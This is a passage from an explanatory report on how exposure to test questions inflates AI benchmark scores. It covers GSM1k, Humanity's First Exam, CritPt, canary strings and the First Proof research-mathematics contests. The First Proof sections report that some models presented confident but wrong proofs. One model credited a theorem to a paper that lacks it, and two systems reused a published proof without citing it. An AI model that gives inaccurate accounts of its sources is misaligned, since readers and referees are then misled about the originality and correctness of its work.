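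Horrocks ran each configuration only once per round of testing, so some of the changes he reports may be due to chance. For example, DeepSeek's R1 answered "walk" in April and "drive" in May. He attributes the change to an update, but a model that was right half the time would go from wrong to right in one of every four pairs of runs.

According to the methodology for *The Carwash Test* (2026), Horrocks deletes each chat so that the test is less likely to influence later answers. This offers little protection, because he also publishes the full transcripts online.

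### Separating better reasoning from exposure

Horrocks says he cannot tell whether Anthropic's models passed because they reasoned better or because they had been exposed to the question. Claude Opus 4.6 did not need exposure to succeed, because it had already answered correctly ten times out of ten in Wunderlich's test, four days after the question appeared. There is no such early result for Opus 4.7, which also passed in May.

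Improvement on the original question does not show whether a model reasons better, because a memorised answer also leads to "drive". A rise from 10% to 90% on one question may also reflect a moderate change in the balance between distance and purpose. A model chooses "walk" about 90% of the time when *s* is 2.2, and "drive" about 90% of the time when *s* is −2.2. Li and colleagues found that the purpose of the trip alone could shift *s* by more than this difference in some models.

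A better test would include the original question, a new question with the same hidden requirement, and a version of each in which walking is the right answer. The table shows how four kinds of model would tend to answer.

| Kind of model | Wash the car | Buy a gift card at the car wash | Have new tyres fitted across the street | Collect a receipt from the tyre shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out whether the car is needed | Drive | Walk | Drive | Walk |
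| Remembers the famous answer | Drive | Drive | Walk | Walk |
| Always favours driving | Drive | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| Considers only the distance | Walk | Walk | Walk | Walk |

Real models will fall between these types, so a tester would need many new questions and several runs of each. It would also help to test older models, because a model that finished training before 15 February 2026 cannot have learned the answer from the publicity. If newer models beat older ones by much more on the original question than on equally difficult new ones, exposure to the original is the likely reason. If they improve by similar amounts on both, and also answer "walk" when the car is not needed, better reasoning is more likely.

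None of these studies compared models from before and after the publicity on both the original and the new questions, though Li and colleagues came closest. Their results stop in July 2026, so they do not cover the latest models. Anyone who repeats the test should write new pairs, because the researchers are releasing theirs along with the answers.

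## New questions kept private: GSM1k and Humanity's First Exam

The car wash question became a weaker test because everyone could read it. Test makers can delay this by keeping new questions and answers in a private test set. GSM1k, from 2024, closely imitates an older public test, so the difference between a model's scores on the two is an estimate of how much exposure to the public test helped it. Humanity's First Exam, from November 2026, consists of easy questions that models have to answer correctly every time.

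### Writing a twin for an old test

OpenAI released GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, in 2021. By June 2024 the best models scored over 95% on it, and nobody outside the developers could tell how much of that score came from recall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how Scale AI paid people to write a second test to match GSM8k.

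Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and had to write a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. In one new problem, Marge earns $15 an hour, works 30 hours a week and wants a car that costs $3,600, so she must work 3,600 / (15 × 30) = 8 weeks. The writers could not use a language model or paraphrase the examples. Another person then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. This check and a final audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. The new answers still tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8k, which can make a problem harder for a model, so the researchers dropped another 170 problems to match the two sets more closely. The remaining 1,205 problems make up GSM1k. The project cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 per problem.

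Zhang and colleagues used three checks to compare the new problems with the old. They showed 19 people sets of four old problems and one new one, and the participants identified the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people had 15 minutes for each test and solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. Zhang and colleagues also ran two language models that were too old to have trained on GSM8k and found little difference. This last check is nearly worthless because such models can hardly do arithmetic. The largest version of GPT-2 solved 0.9% of the old problems and 0.7% of the new. The timed trial is better evidence, though 14 people are too few to rule out a small difference in difficulty.

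### Which models dropped

In the spring and summer of 2024, the researchers ran 63 models on both tests with the same instructions. The table pairs models with similar scores on the old test and adds GPT-4o, which had the highest score on that test.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Change in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 42.8% | 41.9% | −0.9 |
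| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% | −0.9 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |

Seventeen of the 63 models did statistically significantly worse on the new problems, at the usual two-sided 5% level. If exposure had made no difference, only one or two should have dropped that far. (Zhang and colleagues call their *p*-values two-tailed, but the printed figures are one-tailed and so half as large.) The drops clustered by model family. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored about the same on both tests or slightly better on the new one.

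This design gives the cleanest comparison of old and new questions, as the pairs show. If GSM1k were simply harder, both models in a pair should have dropped by similar amounts. Phi-2 lost 6.3 points while Llama 2 70B, which started from almost the same score, lost 0.8, so most of Phi-2's drop must come from something particular to Phi-2. Comparisons between old and recent puzzles, or between normal and unfamiliar spelling, separate exposure from difficulty less clearly. GSM1k is also large, so the standard error of a model's drop is between 1 and 2 points, compared with about 7 for the 56 newest puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange.

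Any remaining mismatch between the old and new problems probably makes the comparison understate recall. People found the new problems slightly easier, and writers who had just read three old problems may have produced some near-copies despite their instructions. Either would raise scores on GSM1k and shrink the gap between scores on the old and new problems.

The result for any one model is less reliable than the overall pattern. The standard instructions included five solved GSM8k problems as examples, and the marking program counted an answer as wrong if it didn't follow their format. When the researchers used other examples and a different answer format, DeepSeek's mathematics model went from 19% to 76% on the old test. Its score on the new test had been 3.1 points higher than on the old one, and was now 6.4 points lower. Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop between the two tests shrank from 6.2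 points to 2.3. The April version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had barely dropped at first, now lost 3.5 points, while the May version gained 1.4. Math-Shepherd lost about 7 points with either set of instructions.

### What no drop means

GPT-4o could have seen GSM8k despite its tiny drop, because a model that can solve 93% of the problems unaided (*r* = 0.929) gains little from recall. By the formula from the first section, recalling a share *m* of the old test adds *m*(1 − *r*) to the score, so remembering a quarter of the answers would add only 0.25 × 7.1, or 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. For the same reason, the model with the biggest drop did not necessarily recall the most. Yi-6B-Chat's 8-point drop corresponds to an *m* of about 0.12, and Math-Shepherd's 7.2-point drop to about 0.29.

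Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations for the leading models' results. Their developers may have kept the test out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have seen it and learned to solve such problems anyway. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the training data of that model alone.

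The models whose scores dropped relied partly on memorisation but also had some real reasoning skill, like the models in the knights and knaves experiment. Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama model more than 25 times its size.

### Can the models that dropped reproduce the old test?

If recall caused the drops, the models with the largest drops should also find the text of GSM8k the most familiar. For each model whose probabilities they could read, the researchers calculated

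(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token of a test problem after seeing the tokens before it, and *c* is the number of characters. Dividing by *c* allows a comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. A higher value means that the model is more likely to produce the problem word for word.

Models with higher values tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (*p* = 0.03). The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the link considerably stronger, but the main text gives it as the correlation itself. If the main text is right, familiarity accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the models' ranking by drop.

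Some models were exceptions. The base version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest value and the version with post-training had the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd's score dropped by 7.2 points, although the model was not especially familiar with the text. Its developers had trained it using a second model that judges the steps of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training exposed it to information about GSM8k's solutions. The Llemma models, whose public training data contains a few GSM8k problems, were familiar with the test, but their scores hardly dropped.

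So a drop can occur even when the model wasn't trained on the test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training problems resembling GSM8k, or trained several versions of a model and released whichever scored best on it. Neither practice is strictly contamination, but both can raise the GSM8k score more than the skill it is supposed to measure. GSM1k measures the combined effect of these practices and contamination, not each one separately, so the *m* in the formula is an upper estimate of recall for a model such as Math-Shepherd.

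### Humanity's First Exam

GSM1k measures how misleading a score on an older test can be. Humanity's First Exam has no matching older test, so it cannot measure recall in the same way. Its makers at Google DeepMind used new questions to test how reliably models handle tasks that most people find easy.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, explain that they began with mistakes people had shared on social media after the release of new models. They used these and other public examples to build a trial set of 500 questions, which they sorted into 23 separate skills, such as counting objects, following a formatting rule or doing simple arithmetic. They then wrote new seed questions for each skill. A seed had to satisfy three criteria:

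- Simplicity: someone can easily explain the task and how a model gets it wrong.
- Relatability: people can solve it with common sense or by looking, without expert knowledge.
- Shock value: a failure seems absurd for a model that can do much harder things.

Each seed also had to test a single skill, and at least one existing model had to have answered it incorrectly. These requirements left 321 seeds. The finished exam has 136 families of four questions, 544 in all, covering 20 of the skills. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a family as a seed and three variations in wording, objects or layout. One published question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order.

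Google DeepMind has published 112 of the questions and keeps the other 432 private. Its researchers wrote the seeds from scratch, so a model cannot have recalled the answers. However, the kinds of mistake the questions test for were already well known, and a developer could have trained a model to avoid them.

### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from what it does reliably. Pass@1, the usual score, is the share of single attempts that are correct. Pass@4 gives credit if at least one of four attempts is correct, and pass⁴ only if all four are. Family pass⁴ is stricter still, because the model must also succeed on the related versions of a question.

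The top five of the 18 models tested scored 96 to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on the family version of pass@4. On family pass⁴, they averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, and the lowest of the five scored 80.5%. Some smaller models did far worse, including one that scored 18.6%.

Some of this decline is plain arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time, and its errors are independent, then the chance of four correct answers in a row is

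0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885,

or about 89%. It would be easy to conclude that the models' 85.8% is roughly what occasional random slips should produce. But family pass⁴ must require more than four correct answers. If it took just one attempt at each of the four versions, a model that got 96% right could fail at most about 4 × 4 = 16% of the families, or 18% allowing for rounding, and the lowest of the top five failed 19.5%.

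Four attempts at each of four versions would make 16 answers. With independent errors, the chance of getting all 16 right would be 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, far below what the models achieved. If that count is right, their mistakes must be concentrated in a few questions that they repeatedly get wrong, while they answer the rest almost perfectly. Taking the most common of several answers would correct random slips, but it does much less for a question that a model usually gets wrong.

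Most of these persistent errors concern pictures. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the two largest groups of errors are misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). A model that miscounts the mugs in a photograph may still reason correctly from that count. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to reasoning, and the 57 text-only families are more relevant.

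### Choosing questions that models fail

The scores also depend on how the researchers chose the seeds. They ran every candidate four times on each of five models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They kept a seed only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong.

A made-up example with one model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose somebody writes 1,000 easy questions. The model has a 99.9% chance of answering each of 950 questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of the other 50, so it scores about 97% overall. The tester runs each question four times and keeps those with at least one error. That leaves about 4 of the 950, by chance, and about 47 of the harder 50. When the tester runs the same model again on these 51 questions, it scores about 54%, because this selection has removed nearly all the questions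 it handles well.

The effect in Humanity's First Exam is probably much milder for the best models, since they still get 96 to 98% of single attempts right, but it runs in the same direction. Companies cannot take 85.8% as the chance that a leading model will reliably handle their own simple tasks, because the figure for ordinary easy questions is likely to be higher. The unsolvable tasks in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* went through a similar filter. So did the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the expert-level test that the newer exam's name refers to, whose makers rejected questions that leading models could answer.

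Selection can also distort a ranking. The filter picks questions that expose weaknesses in its five models, and a model outside the panel is at a disadvantage only where it shares those weaknesses. Models from the same developer may well share some, and the panel included only one OpenAI model, which could have given GPT-6.2 Astra a slight advantage. The smallest model on the panel, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, presumably failed most often, so many of the questions were included because of its failures. A fairer ranking would leave out the panel models, or compare the others only on questions that a model from an unrelated developer had failed.

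Researchers filter out questions that every model gets right because they would otherwise have needed thousands more questions to find the same number of failures. They could filter and still estimate ordinary performance by reporting how many candidates they discarded, or by adding a random sample of unfiltered questions.

The exam's makers are collecting more questions that models fail. Rojas reports that a public contest, open until 15 December 2026, offers $50,000 worth of merchandise for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Adding these will keep the exam difficult as models improve, but scores on later versions will not be comparable with the first ones, because the questions will be different and will have been selected using different models.

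### Public samples as an alarm

Publishing a fifth of the questions lets readers judge what the exam is like. It also creates something close to the GSM1k design. Kelly and colleagues describe the published part as stratified, meaning its mix of categories is similar to that of the whole exam. If a future model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, the likely reason is earlier exposure to the public questions.

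The alarm is not very sensitive. The public questions make up 28 families, compared with 108 private ones. For a model that passes about 85% of families, the standard error of the difference is about 7.6 points, so only a gap of 15 points or more would be statistically significant. Such a model could gain at most 15 points, so it would have to pass every public family to set off the alarm. A larger public sample would help, but it would leave the makers with fewer secret questions.

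As a different way to detect leaks, Zhang and colleagues kept a small number of finished GSM1k problems out of every test. If GSM1k itself leaked, models should do better on it than on the unused problems. The team also committed to publishing everything by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. A fixed date lets outsiders eventually check the questions, at a time when the test has probably lost its value anyway.

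### Who gets to see a private question

To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, a tester has to send the questions there, so a private test set is no longer fully private. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k for every commercial model they tested. They believed that developers do not usually train on such material, but they could not verify it. They also gave the full set to their paper's reviewers, asking them not to share it, and printed 50 problems with their answers.

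The alternative is for the developer to hand over the model, which few will do with their most valuable product. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how to avoid this by putting both the model and the questions in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer. The hardware supplies cryptographic proof that neither party can read the enclave's contents. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in this way using unreleased questions. Google could not see the questions or the replies, and the testers could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

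This prevents the main kind of leak in a private test, but the pilot used a small, fairly old model, and the enclave ran on Google's own cloud. Because the company being tested owns the machine, testers have to trust that the enclave keeps the questions private. The method also doesn't prevent leaks by people who already have the questions for some other reason.

Funders are one such group. OpenAI paid for and owns 300 of the problems in FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test for its model o3, and many of the mathematicians who had written the problems had not known about it. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and it arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems.

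There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a developer that promises not to train on a test can still use scores on it to choose between versions of a model, or commission similar problems. Zhang and colleagues think such practices may explain some of the drops on GSM1k. The withheld solutions are more useful than the promise because Epoch can compare OpenAI's models on the two groups of problems. Google DeepMind is in a similar position with Humanity's First Exam, since it holds all the private questions and also makes some of the models, though it is mildly reassuring that a rival's model came first.

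Keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from finding wrong answers or bad wording. These faults can change a result, as with the supposedly irrelevant remarks in school arithmetic problems, and nobody outside Google DeepMind can check four-fifths of Humanity's First Exam for them.

### CritPt: keeping only the solutions secret

Test makers can also keep only the solutions private. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, present 71 previously unpublished problems, which more than 50 physicists based on their own research. The team released one with its solution as an example and keeps the solutions to the other 70 private. Other researchers can run a model on the problems and submit its answers to an online server, which marks them. A developer who sees the questions during a test therefore learns nothing about the answers. This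 matters more for CritPt than for the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam, because solving a CritPt problem takes expertise.

For this to work, models must not be able to guess or look up the answers. Results in physics are often simple values such as 0, 1/2 or π, so the questions ask for quantities that depend on the details of the system, such as a number with several decimal places or a long formula. Yes-or-no questions are grouped with related ones, and a model gets credit only if all its answers are right. With five such questions, random guessing has a 1 in 32 chance of success. These precautions also make it hard to extract the solutions by submitting repeated guesses to the server.

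The problems are only partly new. Some are modified versions of published results, and others apply a known method to a new system or ask for a calculation that a paper skipped, so many of the methods are on the web. As with an altered riddle, a model that repeats the published formula will get a modified problem wrong, but a model trained on the paper still has an advantage in deriving the answer.

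GPT-5 had the best score on CritPt in 2025, 5.7% without tools. It reached about 10% when it could run code and 12.6% when it could also search the web, so search helped only modestly. Those results are now out of date. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original CritPt among its legacy tests and uses a hard subset of a second version instead.

### Marker strings

Test makers who publish their questions, or fear a leak, can add to their files a long random code that appears nowhere else, often called a canary string. It usually comes with a request that developers not train on the file. The files in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests from 2022, all contain the same code. A developer can search its training data for the code and delete every document that contains it, which is much easier than searching for thousands of individual questions.

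The code can also reveal that a developer did not do so. Nobody could guess it, so a model that writes it out must have been trained on text that contains it. This is stronger evidence than completing the wording of a question, which a model can sometimes do because the ending is predictable. But it does not prove that the model was trained on the questions, because people also quote the code on pages that discuss it. A model that fails to produce the code may still have been trained on the files.

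The larger weakness is that the system depends on cooperation. Developers don't have to search for the code, and one that wanted to cheat could use it to find the test. Even careful developers make mistakes. OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data. The code is also lost when someone copies a question without it into a forum post, a screenshot or a new dataset. It would have done little to protect the car wash question, which spread because people retyped it.

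## First Proof: research problems released with encrypted answers

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, kept its answers secret for about a week and then published them, whereas a private test set has to stay secret for as long as it is in use. The questions come from the mathematicians' own unpublished research, so a model should not have seen the answers before.

### Ten lemmas and a locked file

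In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions on 5 February 2026. Most were lemmas, small results that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger one. Each came from a different team member, who had a proof of about five pages or less and had not made it public. The organisers let models search the web to keep conditions close to those of real research.

On the same day, the organisers posted encrypted copies of their answers, which cannot be read without the key. They released the readable versions at the end of 13 February. Anyone who saved an encrypted copy can unlock it once the key is public and confirm that the answers existed before the contest and that nobody changed them after seeing the submissions.

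Encryption does not prove that an answer is correct, that nobody has published something close to it, or that a model worked without human help. A fixed answer is also less useful for a proof than for a riddle because a problem can have several valid proofs, so an expert still has to read each submission.

Google DeepMind did not have permission to publish its results by the deadline, so its researchers e-mailed them to the organisers 52 minutes beforehand. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they did this to show that their system had not used the released answers.

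The questions could have leaked before the release, because the organisers had tested about 20 candidates on models from Google and OpenAI. They opted out of letting the companies train on these chats, but Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. The organisers didn't include their own answers in the chats, so a leak would mainly have exposed the questions.

### Earlier work behind four of the questions

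Just before the release, the organisers tested ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on the final ten questions. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that the models produced a confident proof for every question but correct ones only for the ninth and tenth. Closely related work had already been published for those two questions and at least two others.

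| Question | Earlier work | Best answer in the organisers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A brief sketch of the proof on the author's website | Cited the sketch as if it were a full proof |
| 5 | A paper whose outline the human proof also follows | Right result, with gaps in the proof |
| 9 | A theorem from 2024 about a simpler case | Essentially correct, by a different argument |
| 10 | A paper containing the main idea of the model's solution | Correct, and more efficient than the human method |

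The models could find an outline of the answer to Question 1 but could not fill in the missing steps.

Question 10 shows how hard it is to rule out earlier work. Its author, Tamara Kolda, thought the model's method was better than her own and planned to borrow from it. She then searched for a technical description of the method and found its main idea in an existing paper that the organisers' checks before the release had missed.

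Near-copies of competition problems are easier to find than those of research problems. Balunovic and colleagues found older web pages with much the same questions as 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. A near-copy of a research problem may instead be a proof technique in a paper about something else, which a search for the question could easily miss. The automated literature check in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models mark university-level proofs, accepts only a solution to the same problem or a faithful rewording of it, and explicitly excludes analogous or more general problems. That rule is sensible for finding copied answers, but it would not flag the 2024 theorem behind Question 9.

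Clues can affect results even when they don't give the full answer. *EULER* (2026), a study of AI agents collaborating on mathematical problems, screened its material and found substantial clues to the answer in 23 cases. The researchers left these out of the main experiment, in which the agents produced an average of 12.8 verified results. When the clues were put back, the average rose by 2.1, mostly because of matching titles and hints about known counterexamples.

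### Why the February results were hard to judge

Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, received the questions exactly as published and worked without human intervention. It offered answers to six of the ten questions. Feng and colleagues consulted experts, most of whom accepted all six answers.

That score combines answers from two versions of Aletheia. One answered four questions correctly and the other five. The team then used its own expertise to pick the better answer to each question. It also chose the experts, some of whom had ties to Google.

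Five of seven experts accepted the proof for Question 8. They essentially agreed about what the proof contained, but disagreed about whether its vaguer steps were good enough for a journal. First impressions were unreliable. Three experts accepted the other version's answer to Question 8 after a quick reading, but the team later downgraded it because of gaps. The team had also guessed that a proof for Question 7 was wrong, but a closer reading showed that it was right.

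OpenAI tested a model that was still in training. The company first said that six of the model's ten proofs were probably correct, but experts then found an error in one of them, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* gives the revised figure as at least five. The model solved the ninth and tenth questions first. OpenAI estimates that the model later solved the fourth and sixth, which Aletheia had left unanswered.

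OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls this a clear breach of the rules, which barred humans from contributing mathematical ideas or helping a model find the core of a problem. Recognising a promising strategy takes mathematical judgement, even if the model came up with the strategy itself. The Stack reports that the researchers did not keep clear records of the transcripts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the suggestions mattered.

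### The second batch, step by step

For the second batch, the organisers set up a non-profit foundation and ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they first asked mathematicians for problems with unpublished proofs of up to eight pages. Each contributor also wrote a statement in advance about what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard it had been to find.

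Contributors could discuss their problems with an AI system only under zero data retention, meaning the provider agrees not to keep the prompts or replies. This closes the gap from February, although contributors still have to trust the provider.

In late April, contributors tried their problems under this arrangement on versions of ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two candidates as a result. A model had immediately reduced one to a published result. For the other, a model found a paper in a search from which the answer followed quickly. No model solved any of the ten problems the organisers kept. An expert also checked each human proof.

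Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers ran ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone and three harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times and have them check and improve the work. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had not been available with zero data retention in April, so OpenAI may have kept copies of the problems from the formal test. That could not have affected the results, because the model had already finished training.

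Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard in June to mark the 39 solutions. The organisers hid the systems' identities behind animal names such as Badger and Ocelot. Two or three referees read each solution, and the organisers used their reports to rate it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. A correct and comprehensible proof had to be rated minor revisions or better, even if its citations were poor.

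| System | Problems passed | Rated essentially flawless | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 2 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | $1,014 |

Between them, the four systems passed seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil had no answer to Problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service. The organisers think ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed it, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed it and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. That may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven".

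No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, a question about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt relied on a theorem that was nearly the same as the statement it had to prove. The attempt attributed this theorem to an older paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but that paper contains no such result. A model's citation is therefore poor evidence that a nearly identical result has already been published, and someone has to check the source.

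Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature, though not necessarily harder (quoted in Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Problem 2, by contrast, was very close to the existing literature.

### Problem 2: a new question with a published method

A Möbius band is a strip of paper with a half twist and its ends joined. In 1977, Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver conjectured that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. Richard Schwartz of Brown University proved this in a paper published in 2025.

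The number √3 comes from a flat fold. Three equilateral triangles of height 1, placed side by side with the middle one upside down, form a strip with slanting ends. Each triangle has sides of 2/√3 and an area of 1/√3, so the strip has an area of √3. Since the strip is 1 unit wide, its average length is √3. Folding it along the two inner edges stacks the triangles and brings the ends together with a half twist. The layers would touch, so a real band has to be slightly longer.

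For Problem 2 of First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper band, which bends without stretching, with a band of triangles that each change shape. In each triangle, the edge along the band's boundary gets shorter and the other two get longer. The limit is still √3, but Schwartz's theorem does not apply to such a band.

Schwartz said in his advance statement that a model would have to either invent its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate the argument. He expected that a good graduate student who knew the paper would solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. He had worked on the original problem on and off for about four years.

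ProofCouncil, Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all passed by adapting Schwartz's argument. The central step is to find two straight lines across the band that end up in the same plane at right angles, like the strokes of a T. ProofCouncil followed parts of Schwartz's paper line by line, using his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite him. Moonshot also used the four labels and cited two older works on Möbius bands, but not Schwartz's paper. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper, but only as background for another part of the proof.

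The labels are unusually good evidence of where a solution came from, because two people who found the same argument independently would be unlikely to choose the same four letters. The labels do not show whether a model remembered the paper from training or read it during the test, because the harnesses could download some papers. Researchers could investigate this using the logs, which the organisers published.

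The three solutions still required more than copying. Momus failed partly because it applied Schwartz's theorem directly to a band that the theorem does not cover. ProofCouncil surprised the referees by constructing a band from six triangles for the second half of the problem. The successful systems could adapt a difficult proof to a new setting, but their success is not evidence that they could have found the proof's central idea.

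Problem 2 met every condition a tester would normally check. The question was new, its solution was unpublished, and the models in the April trials had failed to solve it. Only someone who knew the earlier proof could have predicted how the systems would solve it.

### Problem 5: an approach the contributors had not used

Problem 5 concerns a randomised version of the heat equation, which here models a rod whose ends stay at a temperature of zero. Heat spreads along the rod while random noise disturbs the temperature everywhere, and any point at exactly zero gets an extra push. The problem is to determine whether such a system can have more than one steady state, meaning a pattern of random behaviour that stays the same over time.

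The system can have only one steady state, but the push is so abrupt that the usual methods of proving this seem to fail. The three contributors, Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti, needed four to five weeks for their proof. They showed that the effect of the starting temperatures fades in the long run, which rules out a second steady state.

ProofCouncil first used a recent tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, to show that the push has only a limited total effect. It could then compare the system with a simpler one that has no push and a known steady state. The comparison holds after any finite time, which is a stronger intermediate result than the contributors' long-run one. The contributors had also used the sewing lemma, but differently. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless.

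ProofCouncil's solution differs so much from the contributors' proof that a leak of that proof could not easily explain it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Moonshot did not solve the problem, although ProofCouncil relied mainly on the same underlying model. If that model had memorised a proof, the other two systems should have had a good chance of producing it. ProofCouncil still used published tools, as any mathematician would, and the referees may not know of every related paper. But they were specialists who considered the argument new, and they had identified borrowed material in other solutions.

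Problem 9 offers similar evidence on a smaller scale. The task was to find a way of counting certain objects that would explain a set of numbers in algebra. Three systems passed, with answers that differed from each other and from the human one.

### The third batch

Five systems took the third test in early October 2026, on problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored each solution from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 for correctness counted as a pass. Wrong answers could now lower a system's score, so skipping a problem was sometimes better than attempting it, and Anthropic's entry, Siege, skipped five.

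ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra and several other models, passed nine problems. GPT-6 Astra on its own passed seven, the academic harness MerLean passed four, and Siege passed three. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, passed none. Every problem was passed by at least one of the five systems. GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts cost $36 in total.

First Proof (2026) says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. That is correct for OpenAI's model, but ProofCouncil officially passed six in June, so it gained three unless the problem it lost to a technical fault counts as solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. The rise is large enough to suggest real progress, but ten problems per batch are too few to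 measure it precisely.

Access to the literature may have helped the best systems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the top three, ProofCouncil, GPT-6 Astra and MerLean, could search the web during the test. They also used different models from the other two systems, so the ranking does not show how much the searches contributed.

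Referees considered the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. When a proof leaves out its sources, the referee has to know the literature well enough to recognise a borrowed argument.

### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem has no finished answer that could leak, whereas an unpublished proof still exists in somebody's files. If an AI system solves a problem that really was open, it cannot have recalled the solution.

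This has happened many times since mid-2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December 2026, the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced one of the largest sets of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted results on 372 open problems, with full solutions to 63% and solutions to special cases of another 27%. For 42% of the problems, OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by extensive search, and most of the others were general proofs.

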